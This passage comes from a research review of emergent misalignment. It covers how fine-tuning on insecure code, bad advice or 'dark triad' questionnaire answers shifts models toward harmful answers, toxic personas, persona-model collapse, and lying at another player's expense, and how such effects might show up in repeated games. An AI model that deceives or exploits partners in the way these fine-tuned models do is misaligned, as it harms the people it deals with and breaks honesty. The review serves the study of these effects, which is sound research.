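Another way to avoid this problem is to score fixed answers instead of the ones the model writes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning raises the likelihood of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one. In each of its three fine-tuned models, nine of ten validation pairs shifted towards the harmful answer. In a game, the fixed answers could be the two legal moves. The same measurement would then show whether training had made defection more likely, even if the model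 no longer wrote coherent explanations.

### What determines how far the harm spreads

Harmful training may affect play more in games that resemble the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested the effect of resemblance with ordinary chat prompts, not games, in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. Before training, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average activations of the harmful training prompts. After training, more distant prompts tended to produce less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For answers given before training, the correlation was −0.07.

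The correlation for single prompts is probably weaker than −0.73, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. But format also mattered in a second experiment, where changing the format of the data without changing its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. A payoff table with two permitted moves looks very little like a request for medical advice, so these results suggest that training on bad advice should affect a model's conversation much more than its play in games.

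Other researchers explain emergent misalignment as a change of persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. Strengthening it increases misalignment, and weakening it has the opposite effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that harmful fine-tuning of four open-weight models strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously aligned models. If training changes the default persona in this way, the model might well start to exploit cooperative partners.

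Li and colleagues object that a prompt telling a model to be evil has a different effect from harmful training. With the prompt, the model's answers are no less harmful on questions far from the training data, whereas after harmful training they are. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but it is consistent with a partial change that some prompts bring out more than others.

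Dataset details can also distort these experiments. Rao and colleagues found that about 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign their misaligned model, and that it then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A neutral control for a game experiment should therefore match the other training data in the length, format and number of examples.

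### Persona-model collapse

Harmful training might also damage a model's ability to play different characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this persona-model collapse. They asked each model to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialised in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.1. The researchers then calculated two measures:

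S = average over questions of the standard deviation between the characters' mean answers

R = 1 / average standard deviation of one character's repeated answers to one question

Susceptibility (S) is high when the characters answer differently from one another. If three characters average 1, 2 and 3 on a question, the standard deviation between them is 1. It rises to 2 if they average 0, 2 and 4. Robustness (R) is high when each character keeps giving the same answer. If repeated answers have an average standard deviation of 0.1, R is 10. If that deviation rises to 0.4, R falls to 2.5.

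None of the models Costa and Vicente tested is small. In an earlier abstract, they reported results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o (both of undisclosed size), Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters). Training on insecure code lowered R by an average of 65 per cent and raised S by an average of 55 per cent. In the revised paper, they replaced DeepSeek with Qwen3.5 397B and reported an average fall of 75 per cent in R and an average rise of 70 per cent in S.

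Leaving out DeepSeek explains the larger effects. Its R fell by about 35 per cent, so R must have fallen by an average of about 75 per cent in the other three models in the earlier version. Costa and Vicente excluded DeepSeek because both its secure and insecure copies answered most ordinary questions with code, and only 18 of the insecure copy's 240 answers could be scored. That is a sensible reason to doubt DeepSeek's results, but those results are also the clearest case of harmful and harmless training reducing R equally.

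The secure-code control also changes the interpretation of R for the other models. In the revised paper, secure code lowered R by an average of 60 per cent, four-fifths as much as insecure code did. Most of the lost consistency therefore came from fine-tuning on code, whether or not it was insecure. GPT-4o's results show that S depends much more on the harmful content. The table includes a repeat of the experiment with the Big Five Inventory (BFI).

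| GPT-4o | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at either end of the scale, moral questions | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Answers at either end of the scale, BFI | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Change in S, BFI | – | +1% | +88% |
| Change in R, BFI | – | −57% | −77% |

A rise in S means that the characters' answers are further apart, so it is not an obvious sign of collapse. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to the shift to extreme answers, which makes each character less nuanced. But the characters could still be in the same order on every question. Measuring rank-order stability would show whether the model had confused the characters or only exaggerated their differences.

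R is also very sensitive at a temperature of 0.1. If there are two possible ratings and one scores a full point higher, the model chooses it more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but if the difference is only 0.1, it does so 73 per cent of the time. Training can therefore lower R sharply just by narrowing some differences that were already small. The size of the changes suggests that insecure code did more than that. After secure code, most answers that varied did so by a single point, while after insecure code, 49 to 74 per cent of them varied by two points or more, depending on the model.

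A general loss of ability does not explain the results well. None of the four models in the revised paper lost a detectable amount of general knowledge after training on insecure code, and all three versions of GPT-4o made no mistakes when looking up numbers in a table and replying in the questionnaire's format. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5 397B and the smaller Qwen3.6 35B on harmful advice instead of code, with gentler training settings, S rose by only 4 to 16 per cent. R fell by 38 to 47 per cent, compared with 26 per cent after training on good medical advice. Each result comes from a single training run, so some smaller differences could be due to chance.

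### Small models trained on human choices

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments include memory tests and choices between uncertain rewards. Each model learned to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions, what the participant had seen and their earlier choices.

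Training raised the average probability (geometric mean) that Qwen3 0.6B gave to new participants' choices from about 48 per cent to about 59 per cent. A trained model with 14 billion parameters scored only about one percentage point higher. Size mattered more in 18 experiments that were not in the training data, where only three of the 14 trained models did better than an untrained Qwen3 14B.

Oh and Gobet used non-cognitive and behavioural controls to check whether any fine-tuning would have helped as much, and report that the gain was specific to the cognitive data. They also removed parts of the prompt to test what the models had learned. Without the task instructions, the models kept 84 per cent of their advantage over chance. Their predictions fell below chance when vague phrases such as "some points" replaced the details of what participants saw and earned. The models were therefore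 using the content of the experiments, unlike the tuned Llama 2 7B, which cooperated almost equally often whatever the payoffs.

These results do not show how the models would play. A model trained on thousands of people learns to continue the pattern of whichever participant it is given. In a repeated game, it would continue the pattern of its own first few moves, so a chance defection at the start might change its style of play for the rest of the match. Such a model could reproduce the variety of human play without having a stable persona of its own.

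### From answers to moves

A limited search found no study designed to measure how a small model plays repeated games before and after training on something other than games. The nearest result comes from a control condition in the Red-Black Game experiment by Hsing and colleagues. Training Qwen3 14B on general reasoning raised cooperation, but by more in teams with one trained model than in teams where every model was trained. The effect should not be larger with fewer trained models, so much of it may be noise.

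In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, an older study, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested a small model on a one-player decision before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 180 question-and-answer pairs about being harmless, helpful and honest, holding back a quarter of the pairs for validation. The original model mostly described itself as neutral towards risk. The fine-tuned model called itself risk-averse in 98 per cent of its answers and invested less in a gamble that would either double the stake or lose it. Prompting it to love risk did not easily reverse the change.

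This result supports the suggestion by Rong and colleagues that safety training can make a model cautious in games. But Ouyang and colleagues did not train a copy on neutral data for comparison. The copies trained on only one of the three principles changed less, but they were trained on a third as much data. Investing less was not a mistake, because the gamble's average gain was zero.

Larger models provide some evidence that training on questionnaires can affect decisions involving another player. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and six commercial models on 36 to about 140 questionnaire items, answered as a narcissistic, manipulative or callous person would. The models then chose whether to tell a lie that would benefit them at another player's expense. Those trained on all the items lied in 1.44 of three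 cases on average, compared with 1.03 before training. Training on the opposite answers lowered the models' scores for these traits, so the content of the answers mattered. However, the other player could not retaliate, and Lulla and colleagues left out their interactive games because single-turn tests could not reproduce them.

S and R could at most suggest how reliable a persona's play would be. Suppose a cooperation score has an intraclass correlation of 0.8, with a variance of 0.04 between personas and 0.01 between runs of one persona. If the score changed as much as the questionnaire answers did after fine-tuning on insecure code, the two variances would rise to about 0.12 and 0.16, and the correlation would fall to 0.42. Fine-tuning on secure code lowered R by 60 per cent and left S unchanged, and the same changes in the cooperation score would reduce the correlation to 0.39. Harmless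 fine-tuning could therefore make a persona as hard to measure as harmful fine-tuning does.

The questionnaires are a poor guide to whether a model would cooperate or defect. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave much more harmful answers to open questions, but they still rated care and fairness highly when they answered without a character. A researcher who saw only the ratings might expect the models to cooperate.

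The three explanations of emergent misalignment do predict different results in games.

| Explanation | Play without an assigned role | Play with assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| The default persona becomes darker | More defection against cooperative partners | Less change, if the role replaces the default persona |
| Harm stays close to the training topic | Little change | Little change |
| Persona-model collapse | More variation between runs | More extreme and less repeatable differences between roles |

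Fine-tuning on bad medical advice would test these predictions in small models better than fine-tuning on insecure code, because it affected even the smallest models and a matching set of good advice can serve as a control. Researchers would also need to count invalid moves, since a model that answers a game prompt with medical advice has lost the ability to play rather than become less cooperative.
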